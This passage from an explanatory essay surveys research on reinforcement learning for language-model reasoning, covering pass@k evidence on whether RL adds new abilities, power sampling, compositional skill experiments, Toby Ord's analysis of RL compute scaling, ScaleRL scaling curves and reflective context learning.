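1. The model answers within 1,000 tokens and earns a reward if it is right.
2. It gets up to 6,000 tokens to check that answer and must say yes or no. It earns a reward for a correct verdict.
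3. If the first answer was wrong, it gets another 6,000 tokens to find a better one, with a reward for success.
4. If it succeeds, it writes a short summary of the solution. The reward is higher if the summary reaches the same answer and resembles what the model might have written in the first stage.

No reward flows back to an earlier stage, so a good correction does not reinforce the bad answer that made it necessary. If only 20% of first answers are right, a model could do well at the checking stage by always saying no. To prevent this, a correct yes earns 0.8 in this case and a correct no earns 0.2, so always giving the same answer earns 0.16 on average, whether that answer is yes or no.

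The researchers trained two 1.5-billion-weight models this way and compared them with the same models after ordinary RL. Average accuracy on eight benchmarks, most of them mathematical, rose from 24.9% to 27.9% for the plain model and from 45.9% to 49.8% for one that had already learned to reason from R1's output. The plain model's quick first answers scored 26.8%, better than the version trained with ordinary RL, which had eight times the token limit. The summaries seem to have improved these quick answers, which scored 24.8% without them, though final accuracy hardly changed.

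The comparison is somewhat biased in the method's favor, because a model that goes through the first three stages can use up to 13,000 tokens, against 8,000 for the ordinary version. The gains are modest even before accounting for this difference. The staged models used fewer phrases such as "wait" and "alternatively", but their responses grew longer overall, mostly because they repeatedly checked the same answer in the second stage. Chung and colleagues attribute this to a scoring rule that counted only the last verdict. Within that stage, one reward still covered as many as 6,000 tokens.

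People also had to choose the four stages in advance, and all four rewards depend on a known correct answer. These requirements are not a problem in mathematics, but Stuhlmüller's failed product launch has no known correct answer, and the hard part is working out what the stages were and which of them went wrong.

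## Whether reinforcement learning adds new reasoning abilities

If training 13 parameters can raise a model's mathematics score by ten points, most of the ability was probably in the model already. Many researchers infer from results like this that a base model can write correct solutions to hard problems but rarely does, and that RL only makes those solutions more frequent. Others think RL can also develop methods the base model did not have, just as earlier RL systems developed new strategies in Go.

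An ordinary test score can't settle this, because both accounts predict a higher score after RL. Researchers therefore let both models try each problem many times and compare pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

Pass@1 is average accuracy. At large $k$, pass@$k$ measures how many problems a model can solve at all. If RL adds no new reasoning abilities, the base model should catch up with the RL-trained model as $k$ grows.

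In a hypothetical set of ten problems, the base model solves five 40% of the time, four 2% of the time and one never. Reinforcement learning raises the success rate to 90% on the first five and to 20% on two of the four, but lowers it from 2% to 0.01% on the other two of those four.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | 49% |
| 16 | 61% | 69% |
| 64 | 79% | 70% |
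| 256 | 90% | 71% |
| 10,000 | 90% | 83% |

On a single attempt, the RL-trained model's success rate is more than twice the base model's. By 64 attempts the base model is ahead, because it still solves the two problems on which RL has made success very unlikely. Probabilities must add up to one, so when training favours the approaches that usually work, it makes others less likely, including some that a few problems need. With 10,000 attempts the RL-trained model closes much of the gap. Pass@k therefore measures what a model can solve within $k$ attempts, and failure at any finite $k$ does not prove that the model cannot produce a solution.

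### The base model catches up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, ran this comparison on mathematics, programming and problems that include images. For mathematics, they compared Llama 3.1 8B and the 7, 14 and 32 billion parameter versions of Qwen2.5 with copies that other researchers had trained with GRPO on school and competition problems. Each attempt could use up to 16,384 tokens.

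On all six mathematics benchmarks, the RL-trained models solved more problems at small $k$, but the base models solved more once $k$ reached the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems at $k=128$. Programming and visual problems showed the same pattern. When the researchers ran RL themselves, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell as training went on. They also tried six RL algorithms, including PPO and GRPO. With every algorithm, the trained model's single-attempt accuracy on test problems like those in training was more than 40 points below the base model's accuracy with 256 attempts. The best and worst algorithms differed by only 1.3 points.

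Yue and colleagues also checked whether the base model could plausibly have written the RL-trained model's solutions. They measured perplexity, which is low when a model gives a text high probability. The solutions had low perplexity under the base model, similar to the solutions it was most likely to generate. But this test used only two problems, with 16 solutions each, so the pass@k curves are the main evidence.

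Distillation gave a different result. A Qwen model trained on R1's written solutions stayed well above its base model along the whole curve. Yue and colleagues conclude that a stronger teacher can supply new reasoning patterns, whereas RL as currently practised cannot. But DeepSeek had trained R1 by RL, and the comparison doesn't show where R1's patterns came from.

Newer base models also catch up with their RL-trained versions when given enough attempts. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO and tested it on 120 AIME problems. RL raised pass@1 from 10.3% to 19.8%. The RL-trained model's lead shrank to 4.6 points at 128 attempts and disappeared at 256, where it scored 61.4% and the base model scored 61.6%.

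### Better sampling from an untrained model

If the base model can already produce the solutions, a better way of drawing text from it might do the work of RL. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, proposed drawing whole responses from the power distribution

$$\pi_\alpha(y) \propto p(y)^\alpha$$

where $p(y)$ is the probability the base model gives to a complete response $y$. An exponent $\alpha$ above 1 makes likely responses likelier and unlikely ones rarer. The method involves no training and no checker.

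Sampling from the power distribution resembles lowering a model's temperature, the usual way to make output less random, but *Reasoning with Sampling: Cutting at Decision Points* (2026) explains why the two differ. Lower temperature sharpens each choice of token separately, while the power distribution sharpens complete responses. Suppose a response can open with A, with probability 0.6, or B, with probability 0.4. A has ten equally likely continuations, so each full response that opens with A has a probability of 0.06. B has only one continuation, so its full response has a probability of 0.4. With $\alpha=4$, sharpening the first token alone picks A 84% of the time, since $0.6^4$ is about five times $0.4^4$. The power distribution compares $0.4^4$ with ten times $0.06^4$ and picks B more than 99% of the time. It therefore favours openings that lead to a few likely continuations.

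Computing this distribution exactly would require summing over every possible response, so Karan and Du approximate it by repeated revision. The program writes a passage, goes back to a random point, writes a new continuation, and keeps or rejects it based on the probability the model assigns to each version. They report single-attempt results about as good as RL's, and sometimes better. The revisions are slow, though *Power-SMC* (2026) describes a version 7 to 40 times faster with comparable accuracy.

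Power sampling, which favors the base model's most probable responses, has been a much worse substitute for RL on harder problems. Zhang and colleagues compared the two with the same limit of 8,192 tokens per response. On MATH-500, a fairly easy benchmark, power sampling recovered between 18% and 27% of the gain from RL, depending on the model. On AIME it brought no consistent gain over ordinary sampling, and the share of responses without a final answer rose from 12% to 22%. A longer token limit might have helped.

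Zhang and colleagues then ran the base model and its RL-trained copy side by side to find what the base model was missing. They compared each model's most likely next token. The base model wrote the text, but at the positions where the two differed, about 4% of the total, the program inserted the RL-trained model's choice. This hybrid recovered 90.5% of the RL gain on AIME.

One of the borrowed tokens was always the first word, "Alright". Forcing the base model to start with it, with no other help, recovered 35% of the gain. The rest of the gain was harder to reproduce. RL-trained models often write "Wait" before checking their work, but inserting "Wait" by a fixed rule lowered accuracy from 10% to 4.5%.

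These results support the selection account in one respect, since the base model wrote 96% of the text. But the few tokens taken from the RL-trained model changed the text that followed, and responses became almost twice as long. At 256 attempts, the hybrid solved 67.5% of the problems, significantly more than the RL-trained model alone. Its lead over the base model was nearly as large, though the margin of error included zero. RL training had therefore taught the model something useful about what to write at particular points in a response, even though its own pass@256 was no better than the base model's.

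### Training for longer

The runs behind these comparisons were mostly short. Zhang and colleagues, for example, used their model from step 460. NVIDIA's ProRL, or prolonged reinforcement learning, tests whether more training changes the result. It starts from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek distilled from R1, and adds several measures to GRPO to keep the model's attempts varied over thousands of steps.

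According to NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL*, ProRL showed that longer training could expand what a model can solve. The article, which introduces a successor method, also reports that progress stalled after thousands of steps and performance sometimes began to decline.

*The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) compared ProRL's model with its starting model question by question. Four of the paper's eight authors had also worked on ProRL, so it was not a hostile review. It gave each model thousands of attempts at most questions, up to 8,192 in mathematics, and recorded which questions each solved at least once. Out of 3,404 questions, the second version of ProRL's model solved 48 that the starting model never did, and failed to solve 175 that the starting model had solved. When success is very rare, luck decides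 which model solves some questions, but luck would not produce such a lopsided count.

Results varied by task. On a hard graph-colouring task, the first version of ProRL's model was right 96% of the time on a single attempt, compared with 12% for the starting model, but both solved every question within 2,048 attempts. On a puzzle about counting animals' legs, ProRL's model was right 28% of the time on one attempt, compared with 4% for the starting model, but after 1,024 attempts it had solved 30% of the questions and the starting model had solved 40%. On three other tasks, including a graph-colouring task with 20 points, ProRL's model was still ahead at the largest number of attempts tested. Longer training can therefore enable a model to solve new problems, but in these tests the model gained fewer than it lost.

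### Combining skills the model has only separately

Nobody can be sure what a model trained on much of the internet had learned before RL, so several groups have built artificial tasks in which they control what the model learns beforehand. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, argue that RL creates new skills by combining old ones. In their earlier write-up of the paper, the task is to predict what happens to a string of characters when functions transform it. If $g$ doubles every letter and $f$ reverses the string, then $f(g(\text{ab}))$ is "bbaa". According to Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, the models first learned each function alone and saw no combinations. RL then taught them to combine functions, and this ability carried over to new settings.

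Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, got a different result with arithmetic problems that use the numbers 0 to 10 under scrambled names, where results of 11 or more wrap around. Some problems give a starting number and a series of operations and ask for the result. Others give the result and ask for the starting number. They taught a 1.5-billion-parameter model to reason forwards from the start, backwards from the result, or sometimes one way and sometimes the other, then ran RL on longer problems.

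RL barely improved a model that had learned only forward reasoning, from 57.0% to 58.3%. The model that had learned both forward and backward reasoning went from 47.0% to 95.7%, mainly because RL taught it which method suited which problem. This is an unusually clear example of selection. But RL also improved the methods themselves. The model that had learned only backward reasoning rose from 38.9% to 96.0% on the problems suited to it. When the researchers chained problems together so that each answer fed into the next, RL helped only if the earlier training had included some two-part chains, even though the model could already handle each part alone. With those examples, it learned chains of three to five parts. Krishnamurthy and colleagues acknowledge that this is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result.

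Training on separate skills alone rarely teaches a model to combine them. *OMEGA* (2025) tested this with mathematical skills, and *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) tested it with operations on data structures such as arrays. In *OMEGA*, models often scored above 69% on the individual skills but nearly always failed problems that needed both. In the data-structure study, RL on combined tasks greatly improved performance on them and largely preserved or improved the separate skills. These results are compatible with Yuan and colleagues' findings, because their RL rewarded combining skills.

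Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) make the strongest case that RL can produce new methods, in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*. They trained a small model from scratch on a rewriting game with rules such as "ae" can become "c" and "bc" can become "a". Pretraining covered only single steps. In RL, the model had to reduce a long string to the right final letter within 256 tokens, for a reward of 1 or 0. For the harder problems, the ordinary step-by-step solution was too long to fit within that limit.

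On the two hardest levels, the pretrained model solved none of 32 problems in 1,024 attempts each. After RL, the model solved such problems reliably within 16 attempts. The researchers knew every rule, so they could check how. The model had learned to jump from "bae" straight to "a", merging two legal steps into one, and to carry out unrelated steps at the same time. These shortcuts began to spread around iteration 5,000, and the model then reused them on other problems.

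Abdulsalam and colleagues also trained a copy of the model to imitate its own successful attempts. It improved faster at first, then levelled off. It also tried many shortcuts, but most were invalid, because a successful attempt can include a bad step and imitation copies the whole attempt. GRPO, which also learns from failures, kept invalid shortcuts rare. The token limit complicates the claim of a new ability, since the pretrained model might have solved some of these problems one step at a time under a higher limit. But the merged steps were not in its pretraining data, and the researchers found a similar effect when they trained Qwen3-4B to simplify logic circuits.

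### Why the results conflict

Lucky guesses distort the comparison at large $k$. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing would find the right answer to 64% of problems within 1,024 attempts and to nearly all of them within 8,192. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the base model also spread its guesses more widely, averaging 9.4 different answers in 16 attempts, compared with 8.0 for the RL-trained model. On AIME 2024, Wu and colleagues report 93.3% for the starting model and 83.3% for the first ProRL model at 8,192 attempts. That is 28 problems against 25, a gap that a few lucky guesses could explain.

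Guessing can't explain all of the base models' correct answers. Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on the 25 school problems that it solved less than 5% of the time, and found at least one sound solution to 24 of them. They also found sound solutions to five of the six such AIME problems they could judge. The base models also caught up with the trained models in programming, where passing every test by guessing is almost impossible.

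The length of training matters too, though more of the same training doesn't always help. Krishnamurthy and colleagues stopped after at most 1,000 steps, while Abdulsalam and colleagues' shortcuts took about 5,000 iterations to appear. This difference may explain why their results disagree, but steps in such different experiments aren't directly comparable. However, Yue and colleagues saw pass@256 fall as training continued, and Wu and colleagues found that early gains in coverage on two benchmarks later disappeared.

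Much depends on what the model could do before RL began. Qu proposes measuring whether it can carry out each step of a solution, and whether it ever produces a complete one. In simplified form, the two measurements lead to these predictions:

| Can it do each step? | Does it produce complete solutions? | Likely effect of RL |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Often enough to find | Success becomes more frequent, with little change at large $k$ |
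| Yes | Rarely or never | The model may learn a new combination, if some attempts succeed |
| No | Rarely or never | Little, until other training supplies the missing skills |

Mathematics problems on which the base model catches up would belong in the top row, and the combination experiments in the middle row. Qu tested the idea on artificial tasks with three small models. Some of the models could perform every step reliably but gained nothing from RL, because they never produced a complete solution that could earn a reward. A modest number of worked examples of combining the steps made success possible, and RL then produced large gains. The same difference could explain why Yuan and colleagues succeeded where Krishnamurthy and colleagues failed, although neither group measured it in this way.

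GRPO can't learn from problems on which the model's success rate is zero, and these are the problems that most need a new method. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) presents a curriculum, a planned sequence of training tasks, as a way past this limit. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) supports choosing task difficulty carefully. In its controlled experiment, RL raised pass@128 by up to 42% when the tasks were slightly harder than those in pretraining, but produced no gain when the tasks were already familiar or much too hard.

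A final source of confusion is the training between pretraining and RL. ProRL's starting model had already learned from R1's long solutions, which may have left less for RL to discover. If a model gains a skill during mid-training or distillation, RL will appear only to have selected it, even though the original base model may never have had it. Qu cites a 2026 study by Bansal and colleagues that is consistent with this. RL improved both pass@1 and results at higher $k$ when they ran it directly on partly pretrained models, but it mostly concentrated the output on fewer solutions when they first trained the models on worked examples.

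### Bringing rewards into pretraining

The position paper *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining* (Han, Pari and colleagues, 2025) argues, more radically, that passive text prediction itself limits models and that RL should start earlier. On this view, the base model's dominance in pass@k tests results from the order of training. By the time RL starts, a model has spent nearly all its training learning to continue existing text, so RL can do little more than select among behaviors the model has already learned.

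Bansal and colleagues' results give some support to starting RL earlier, since it already helped substantially at a fairly early stage of pretraining. But those models had already learned from a lot of text by then, so the experiment doesn't show that rewards could replace text prediction. Krishnamurthy and colleagues recommend more varied examples before RL, because their model could choose between two methods only after it had seen both. The case for using rewards from the outset would be stronger if doing so produced useful methods that text prediction followed by RL did not.

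### Where the deliberation comes from

If RL mostly selects among abilities a model already has, then reasoning models learned from human writing or another model's solutions how to check their work, backtrack and break a problem into parts, and RL taught them when to do so. This would favor Stuhlmüller's approach, which is to get from imitation to reasoning with as little blind search as possible. Other methods might then find much of what the search finds, though the failure of power sampling on AIME shows that an easy substitute may not exist. The same result would be a problem for Silver and Sutton's argument, which depends on agents finding what human data doesn't contain.

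If RL can build new skills from old ones, the critics' case is weaker. In the rewriting game, a model trained with a fixed rule and one bit of feedback per attempt found shortcuts that nobody had shown it, without reasoning about what each attempt had taught. Selection explains more of the evidence from mathematics, but the controlled experiments make it hard to maintain that RL can only select. The largest model in any of these comparisons had 32 billion weights, so the balance could be different in the leading laboratories' bigger models and longer runs. The complaint about waste still holds either way, since a learner that could reason about its attempts might notice long before iteration 5,000 that two steps always go together.

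## What more reinforcement learning compute buys

Whether RL builds new abilities or selects existing ones, laboratories have devoted more and more compute to it. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) put R1-Zero's RL training at 100,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one AI chip working for an hour), only 3.75% of its pretraining compute. OpenAI used more than ten times as much RL compute for o3 as for o1.

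A reasoning model can also use more compute after training, by writing a longer chain of thought before it answers. Researchers call the compute used at this stage inference compute. The developer pays for RL training once, but inference compute adds to the cost of every answer.

When OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, it published two charts side by side. One showed the model's AIME score rising with RL compute, the other with thinking compute, and both sets of points lay close to a straight line. The horizontal axes were logarithmic, so each equal step to the right multiplied the compute by the same factor. A straight line on such a chart means

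$$\text{score} = a + b\,\log_{10} C$$

where $C$ is compute and $b$ is the number of points gained from each tenfold increase. The line looks like steady progress, but every further gain of $b$ points takes ten times as much compute as the one before.

### Ord's reading of the slopes

Toby Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (November 2025), noticed that the RL line was only half as steep as the thinking line. A hundredfold increase in thinking compute took the score from about 20% to 80%, or 30 points for each tenfold increase. A hundredfold increase in RL compute took it from about 33% to 66%, or roughly 15 points for each tenfold increase. Extending both lines over the same range gives these costs:

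| AIME score | Thinking compute needed | RL compute needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 1 |
| 35% | 3 | 10 |
| 50% | 10 | 100 |
| 65% | 32 | 1,000 |
| 80% | 100 | 10,000 |

Halving the slope doubles the number of tenfold increases in compute needed for the same gain, which squares the factor by which compute must grow. In the last row, the final 15 points use nine tenths of the RL compute.

Ord rounds up a little, but this hardly affects his argument. At exactly 33 points per hundredfold, going from 20% to 80% would take about 4,300 times the RL compute. A later OpenAI chart, which covers o1 and o3, rises from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in compute. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take about 7,400 times as much.

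Ord also checked the exchange rate by comparing how many tokens two models need for the same score. OpenAI trained o3 with about ten times as much RL as o1, and o3 matched o1's scores with about a third of the tokens, as the slopes predict. GPT-5 needed about a third of o3's tokens on SWE-bench, a test of software repair, and on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Ord says this would fit another tenfold increase in RL, but this comparison is much weaker because OpenAI had not said how much RL it used for GPT-5. The RL training curves come from only one company and one mathematics competition.

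Ord thinks RL has helped mostly by making long chains of thought useful. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 was only slightly better than its likely base model, Sonnet 3.6, when both wrote the same number of tokens. Most of its advantage came from reasoning for about 30 times as long, and users pay for the extra tokens.

A commenter on the October version of the essay *How well does RL scale* objected that this comparison misses the main reason to do RL. Extra thinking stops helping a given model at some point, and RL raises the level at which it stops. If 10,000 times more RL were worth only 100 times more thinking, xAI could let the purely pretrained version of Grok 4 think 100 times as long and get the same results. Ord agreed that RL makes longer thinking productive, but replied that someone still has to pay for the thinking. Many people pay about $1 a day for AI, and few could pay $1,000.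 The commenter expected people to pay much more for models that could finish much longer tasks. Because of the plateau the commenter described, Ord's equivalence between RL and thinking holds only where more of either still improves results.

### How Ord gets to a million

Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times as much pretraining compute as the last. Ord estimated that a similar boost from RL would take about 1,000,000 times as much RL compute. Andy Jones, in a 2021 study of board games, and Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson of the research institute Epoch AI, in a 2023 analysis, both estimated that 100 times more training compute improves performance about as much as 1,000 times more thinking compute. RL needs twice as many tenfold increases in compute as thinking does for the same gain, so it needs six where thinking needs three.

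Both ratios act on the exponent, so small errors in them change the result by a large factor. Ord's calculation gives $2 \times 1.5 \times 2 = 6$ tenfold increases, or a factor of one million. If the ratios were 1.25 and 1.75 instead of 1.5 and 2, the factor would be about 24,000. The first ratio comes partly from board games and the second from two lines on a chart, so the million is best read as "a very large number".

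His point about costs is more robust. While RL was a tiny part of training, multiplying it by ten added little to the total cost. Raising RL compute from 1% of pretraining compute to 10%, for example, raises the total training cost by about 9%. A chart from xAI suggested that the two were equal for Grok 4 in July 2025. From that point, another tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total cost by 5.5, and the next tenfold increase multiplies it by about nine. A millionfold increase from Grok 4's level would mean replacing each of the 200,000 chips that trained it with five data centres, each with 200,000 chips.

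Ord concluded that cheap RL scaling was nearly over. In October 2025 he expected ten times as much RL compute to bring perhaps one more jump in reasoning beyond GPT-5. By November he thought ten or a hundred times as much might bring "another jump or two".

### Why the line might be flatter

Ord linked the shallow slope to the small amount of information in each reward. Another commenter, whom he addresses as Jacob, pointed out a mistake in this. Suppose RL always needs 10,000 times as much compute as pretraining to learn the same thing. Then its score is

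$$a + b\,\log_{10}\!\left(\frac{C}{10{,}000}\right) = (a - 4b) + b\,\log_{10} C$$

The line moves down by $4b$, but its slope is still $b$. RL can have a shallower slope only if it becomes less efficient as training goes on.

Jacob suggested some reasons why it might. Harder tasks need longer attempts, so each reward has to cover more tokens. A model can also overfit to its training problems, so that later training improves its score on other problems less. He thought developers could reduce overfitting by collecting more and better tasks, which had not been worth the money while RL compute was cheap.

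Ord accepted that he had been making a qualitative connection and tried to work out the effect of longer attempts. DeepSeek's chart for R1-Zero shows responses growing steadily from about 500 tokens to about 9,000 over 8,000 training steps. If the cost of a step grows in proportion to the number of steps already taken, total compute grows with the square of the number of steps. A hundred times as much compute then pays for only ten times as many steps. If the score depends on the logarithm of the number of steps $s$,

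$$b\,\log_{10} s = b\,\log_{10}\sqrt{C} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,b\,\log_{10} C$$

and the slope is halved.

This explains part of the gap. Ord's million-fold figure holds only if RL needs three times as many tenfold increases in compute as pretraining, and the growing length of attempts accounts for a factor of two. He admitted that the derivation rested on a couple of large assumptions. Jacob guessed that RL needs 1.5 to 2 times as many, which would put the RL equivalent of a GPT generation somewhere between 1,000 and 10,000 times. He also noted that developers could get a better slope by controlling how long attempts become. Meta later did something similar with its model Muse Spark, whose RL training penalised it for using too many reasoning tokens, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Life After Llama*.

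### The fitted curve and its ceiling

Ord had to estimate his slopes from marketing charts with the absolute numbers removed. Khatri and colleagues ran their own experiments, using more than 400,000 GPU-hours. Most of them did the work at Meta. They mainly trained a model with 8 billion weights on about 53,000 mathematics problems, holding back 1,000 of these for testing. Every 100 training steps, the model made 16 attempts at each test problem.

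They found that a straight line was the wrong shape for a long run, because a pass rate can't rise forever. Their results fit an S-shaped curve:

$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

$R_0$ is the starting pass rate and $A$ is the ceiling, the pass rate the run would approach with unlimited compute. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises. With $B = 2$, close to the value they found for their best method in one comparison, the model has made 10% of its gain at a third of $C_{\text{mid}}$ and 90% at three times $C_{\text{mid}}$. At ten times $C_{\text{mid}}$ it has made 99%, and more compute adds almost nothing.

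The formula lets researchers ask whether a design choice raises the ceiling or only gets the model there sooner. Khatri and colleagues tested many choices separately before combining the best into a method they call ScaleRL:

| Choice | Ceiling | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Higher numerical precision in the model's last layer | Rises from 0.52 to 0.61 | Little reported |
| A different cap on large changes in token probability (CISPO in place of DAPO's) | Much higher | Faster |
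| Responses of up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | Higher | Slower at first |
| Larger batches of problems | Higher | Slower at first |
| Writing new attempts while the weights are being updated | About the same | Much faster |
| Dividing advantages by the standard deviation, or not | About the same | About the same |

The last row tests the choice that separates GRPO from Dr. GRPO, and the result suggests that the bias theorists have found in GRPO matters little in practice, at least here. In the rows on response length and batch size, the option that does worse early in training does better later, so comparing methods with little compute can mislead.

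The ceilings in the table depend more on the whole recipe than on any single choice. Khatri and colleagues also started with the complete ScaleRL method and reversed one choice at a time, using 16,000 GPU-hours per run. Most versions reached nearly the same ceiling, but at different speeds. Even the precision fix, which added nine points in the earlier test, made little difference to the small model, though it helped a larger one.

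To test the curve's forecasts, the researchers fitted it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run and predicted the next 50,000. The results were close to the prediction. They did the same with Llama 4 Scout, a much larger model, fitting the first 16,000 GPU-hours and predicting up to 45,000. Scout had a much higher ceiling and passed the small model's best result with a sixth of the RL compute. So a flattening curve means that the model has gained most of what it can from this recipe and these problems, and a better base model may start a new curve.

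These forecasts extended two to three times beyond the data, compared with the six tenfold increases in Ord's calculation. They also predicted scores on problems from the same collection as the training problems. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tested forecasts in other subjects. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model for 200 steps, fitted a straight line and an S-curve to the results, and then continued training to step 350. The two fits were almost indistinguishable over the first 200 steps. After that, a run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line, while a run on mathematics and code flattened. The forecasts were good for mathematics but unreliable for coding and planning.

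More RL also did not consistently improve performance outside the subject used for training. A Qwen and a Gemma model trained on the same mathematics problems both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one got better while the other got worse. This partly supports Ord's suspicion that RL deepens a skill without adding much breadth, although the effect clearly depends on the base model.

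### Better pretraining makes RL go further

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, used chess to study pretraining and post-training together, because a full experiment with large language models would cost too much. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion weights on human games, taught them to write out possible continuations before moving, and then trained them on chess puzzles with GRPO. A model earned a reward of 1 only if it found every correct move.

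For a given model, each tenfold increase in RL compute added a fixed amount to the score, as in OpenAI's charts, but that amount was larger for models that had seen more games in pretraining. Models that predicted human moves better before RL also scored higher after it, and this relationship became almost perfectly consistent at large amounts of RL. A smaller experiment on mathematics with a billion-weight language model showed the same pattern. The slope Ord measured is therefore unlikely to be a fixed property of RL.

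Shen and colleagues also calculated how to split a fixed budget between pretraining and RL. Small budgets should go almost entirely to pretraining, because RL on a weak model achieves little. As the budget grew, the best share for RL rose from 5% to 32% for a 20-million-weight model. For the larger models, more RL barely changed the rate of at least one success in 16 attempts, while more pretraining still raised it. Meta, by contrast, reported in April 2026 that both single-attempt and 16-attempt success rose log-linearly as it trained Muse Spark with RL. However, Meta measured this on the training problems, where improvement is easiest.

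A laboratory must also decide how to divide its RL budget. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, spent about 120,000 GPU-hours on this with three models of 4 to 8 billion weights. They counted the budget in rollouts:

$$C = \text{problems per batch} \times \text{attempts per problem} \times \text{updates}$$

The best number of attempts per problem grew with the compute budget and then levelled off, in one set of runs at 512, where 2,048 attempts did no better. The extra attempts made the model more consistent on easy problems and produced rare successes on hard ones. When 1% of attempts succeed, most groups of eight contain no success, but more than 99% of groups of 512 contain at least one, although about 507 of the 512 attempts still fail.

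### Frontier models since Ord's forecast

Progress has not visibly slowed since November 2025. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into a single scale. GPT-5 scored 150 on it in August 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026 (Epoch AI, *GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). That is a gain of about 16 points a year, compared with the 14 a year that Epoch AI measures for the best models since September 2024.

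The change in mathematics was larger. When Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of them. QbitAI (2026) reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that GPT-6 Astra had solved 97.6%. Epoch AI had since corrected many errors and reduced the set from 50 problems to 43, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but the corrections can't account for most of the rise. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many include proofs that a computer can check, and OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors.

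Ord did not predict that progress would stall within a year, and what he did predict is harder to judge. He allowed for one or two more jumps from cheap RL, and two jumps could look much like the progress seen since. He also expected thinking compute to keep producing gains, and a benchmark score does not separate a model that reasons better from one that reasons for longer. In the comments on *How well does RL scale*, he said he thought progress would slow, but he gave no date, and his main claim was that adding compute would do less to drive it.

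Laboratories don't publish how much of the improvement came from RL. Meta's announcement of Muse Spark 1.2 is typical. Meta wrote that it "significantly scaled up training compute on coding tasks" and made the training environments more varied (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Introducing Muse Code and Muse Spark 1.2*). Better pretraining, better data, improved algorithms and longer thinking could each explain part of the improvement. If Ord's 15 points for each tenfold increase applied to FrontierMath, RL compute would have had to grow more than a millionfold to produce the rise by itself. So either FrontierMath scores rise much faster with RL compute, or much of the gain came from other sources.

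OpenAI evidently still thinks larger RL runs are worth paying for. In *Path to Astra* (2026), it described pausing its largest planned RL run over safety concerns and restarting it at the end of August. To find out what such a run contributes, a laboratory would have to train copies of one base model with different amounts of RL and test them all with the same limit on thinking tokens.

### When an attempt is expensive

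Mathematics suits RL unusually well because a model can attempt the same problem 512 times at once, a program can mark the answers, and failures harm nobody. A developer can therefore let most attempts fail. Cheng, Xie and colleagues could measure their total compute in rollouts because generating text was the main use of it. Games have similar advantages. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) found that the best model size, batch size and learning rate for the simulated game Craftax all followed predictable trends as compute grew, and used those trends to train an agent to a record score of 54%.

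Suppose each attempt is a laboratory experiment that takes a week, and the laboratory can run a hundred at once. Khatri and colleagues' standard batch contained 768 attempts, 16 at each of 48 problems. One update of that size would take nearly eight weeks, and 200 updates would take almost thirty years. More computer chips would not help, because they would sit idle for nearly all that time while the experiments ran. In medicine or power grid control, a single failed attempt could also do serious harm.

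A simulator can replace some real-world attempts with ones that need fewer resources, but the model then learns what works in the simulator, even where the simulator is inaccurate. Many tasks fall between mathematics problems and laboratory experiments in the resources each attempt needs. A programming agent may work for hours before a test shows whether it succeeded, so each attempt uses far more compute than an attempt at a mathematics problem.

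The scaling studies provide little evidence about expensive attempts, because their tasks can be marked quickly and automatically. Khatri and colleagues leave even RL for agents that act over many turns to future work. If gains on a slow task also followed a straight line on a logarithmic axis, a laboratory that had improved over its first 100 experiments would need 900 more to improve by the same amount again, and another 9,000 to do so a third time.

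## Learning by written reflection while the weights stay fixed

A laboratory that can run only a hundred experiments a week has to learn more from each one. One way is to have a language model read the full record of an attempt, work out what went wrong and write the lesson down. The weights stay fixed, but the next attempt goes differently because the agent's context now contains different instructions or notes. Stuhlmüller proposed something similar, letting the system around a model learn while the model stays fixed. The method is also the first half of Karpathy's system prompt learning.

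In each round, the agent attempts a task with its current context. A language model then reads the record of the attempt, the result and any other feedback, and writes a reflection on what caused the result. The same model or another one uses the reflection to edit the context, and the agent tries again. Vassilyev, Berrios and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Context Learning*, write one round as

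$$C_{t+1} = f\big(C_t,\; g(\tau_t, r_t, C_t)\big)$$

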